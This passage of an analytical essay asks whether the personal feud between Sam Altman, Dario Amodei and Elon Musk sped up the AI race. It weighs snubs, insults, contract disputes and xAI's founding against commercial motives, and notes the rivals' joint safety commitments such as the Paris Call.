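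Commercial interests do not easily explain some of what the two men have said and done. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had the technology leaders join hands and raise them for a photograph. Altman and Amodei touched elbows instead. To Vima also reports that Amodei, speaking to colleagues, compared the lawsuit between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. Amodei called Brockman's $25 million donation to a group supporting President Donald Trump "evil".

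Other exchanges mix personal and commercial motives. Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked chatbots with ads in them. The advertisements did not name OpenAI, which had decided to put ads in ChatGPT, but Altman publicly called the campaign dishonest. Anthropic presents itself internally as the "healthy alternative" to its competitors, and Amodei has likened them to tobacco companies. Anthropic could have chosen this approach without any personal dislike, since it makes its own product look better.

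The dispute over military work is similar. After Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its AI, Altman announced a deal for OpenAI to do classified work. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI was "mendacious" and that its conduct fitted a pattern he had often seen from Altman. Another supplier might have taken the contract, but Amodei attributed OpenAI's decision to Altman's character.

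OpenAI's employees hold a similar view of the Amodeis. Roose reports that they privately describe the siblings as power-hungry people who make a show of virtue, and accuse them of warning about AI while speeding up the race. Amodei called Altman and OpenAI "evil" on Anthropic's internal messaging system. During the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, a communications executive asked him to delete the message in case it leaked. Each side sees the other as dangerous and insincere, but the language quoted from Amodei is harsher than anything quoted from Altman.

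| Conduct | Commercial reasons | What the feud may add |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing models close together | The companies want the same customers | Nothing that outsiders can detect so far |
| Racing to list shares | The first can influence valuations and accounting | A wish to make one's own chief executive the leading voice |
| Disputing revenue | Investors compare the figures | Perhaps a harsher tone |
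| Restricting bankers | Each has secrets to protect | Perhaps stricter terms |
| Insults and snubs | Some value as publicity | Most of the explanation |

The feud best explains the behavior least likely to affect the speed of AI development, such as refusing to hold hands. It could still do less visible harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team takes more risk when it thinks its rival's victory would be a disaster, and a founder who considers his rival evil may well think that. The experiments on rivalry also suggest that people are more willing to deceive when they face a personal rival. But no public account shows that Altman or Amodei approved a larger budget or a weaker safety test because of what he thought of the other.

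### Musk and xAI

Musk's founding of xAI is a second test of whether a feud sped up the race, because he was openly hostile to Altman. He accused Altman of a "bait and switch" in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and started xAI in March 2023. That same month, he also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

Musk's anger at Altman probably contributed, but he had other reasons. ChatGPT had just shown how valuable a chatbot could be, and Musk had been worrying about Google's control of AI for a decade. He may also have wanted to run a laboratory himself. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI and wanted it to pass to his children. This is one litigant's description of another, but Musk's emails from 2017 confirm that he sought initial control.

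If someone Musk trusted had replaced Altman in early 2023, Musk might have tried to rejoin OpenAI instead of competing with it. But by then Microsoft had a large stake, and nobody could have offered him the control he had once asked for. Founders who had no quarrel with Altman also started laboratories that year. Former researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in France in April, and DeepSeek began work in China. xAI was a rich competitor and spent a great deal, but the field would have become crowded without it.

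### Other competitors and joint commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic faced pressure from Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories, whose leaders had no part in the split. VandeHei's summary of Roose describes Google's Hassabis as a scientist forced to sprint in a race he did not want. He had doubted that simply making language models larger would work, but ChatGPT's popularity forced Google to hurry. A reconciliation between Altman and Amodei would not have removed the pressure that ChatGPT put on Google, or the pressure that Google later put on OpenAI and Anthropic.

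Their hostility has not prevented cooperation either. According to headlines listed with 龙's article, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly called for slower AI development and international coordination in September 2026, and Microsoft backed a slowdown in frontier work. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth"). The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate".

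The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a company that wanted to look responsible before selling shares might sign it without intending to slow down. Companies that deeply distrust each other can also call for everyone to slow down, since each may want a binding rule because it does not expect the other to hold back voluntarily. But if personal hostility were the main obstacle to cooperation, Altman and Amodei should have been among the last to sign the same document. Google and Meta, which had no comparable feud with either of them, did not sign.
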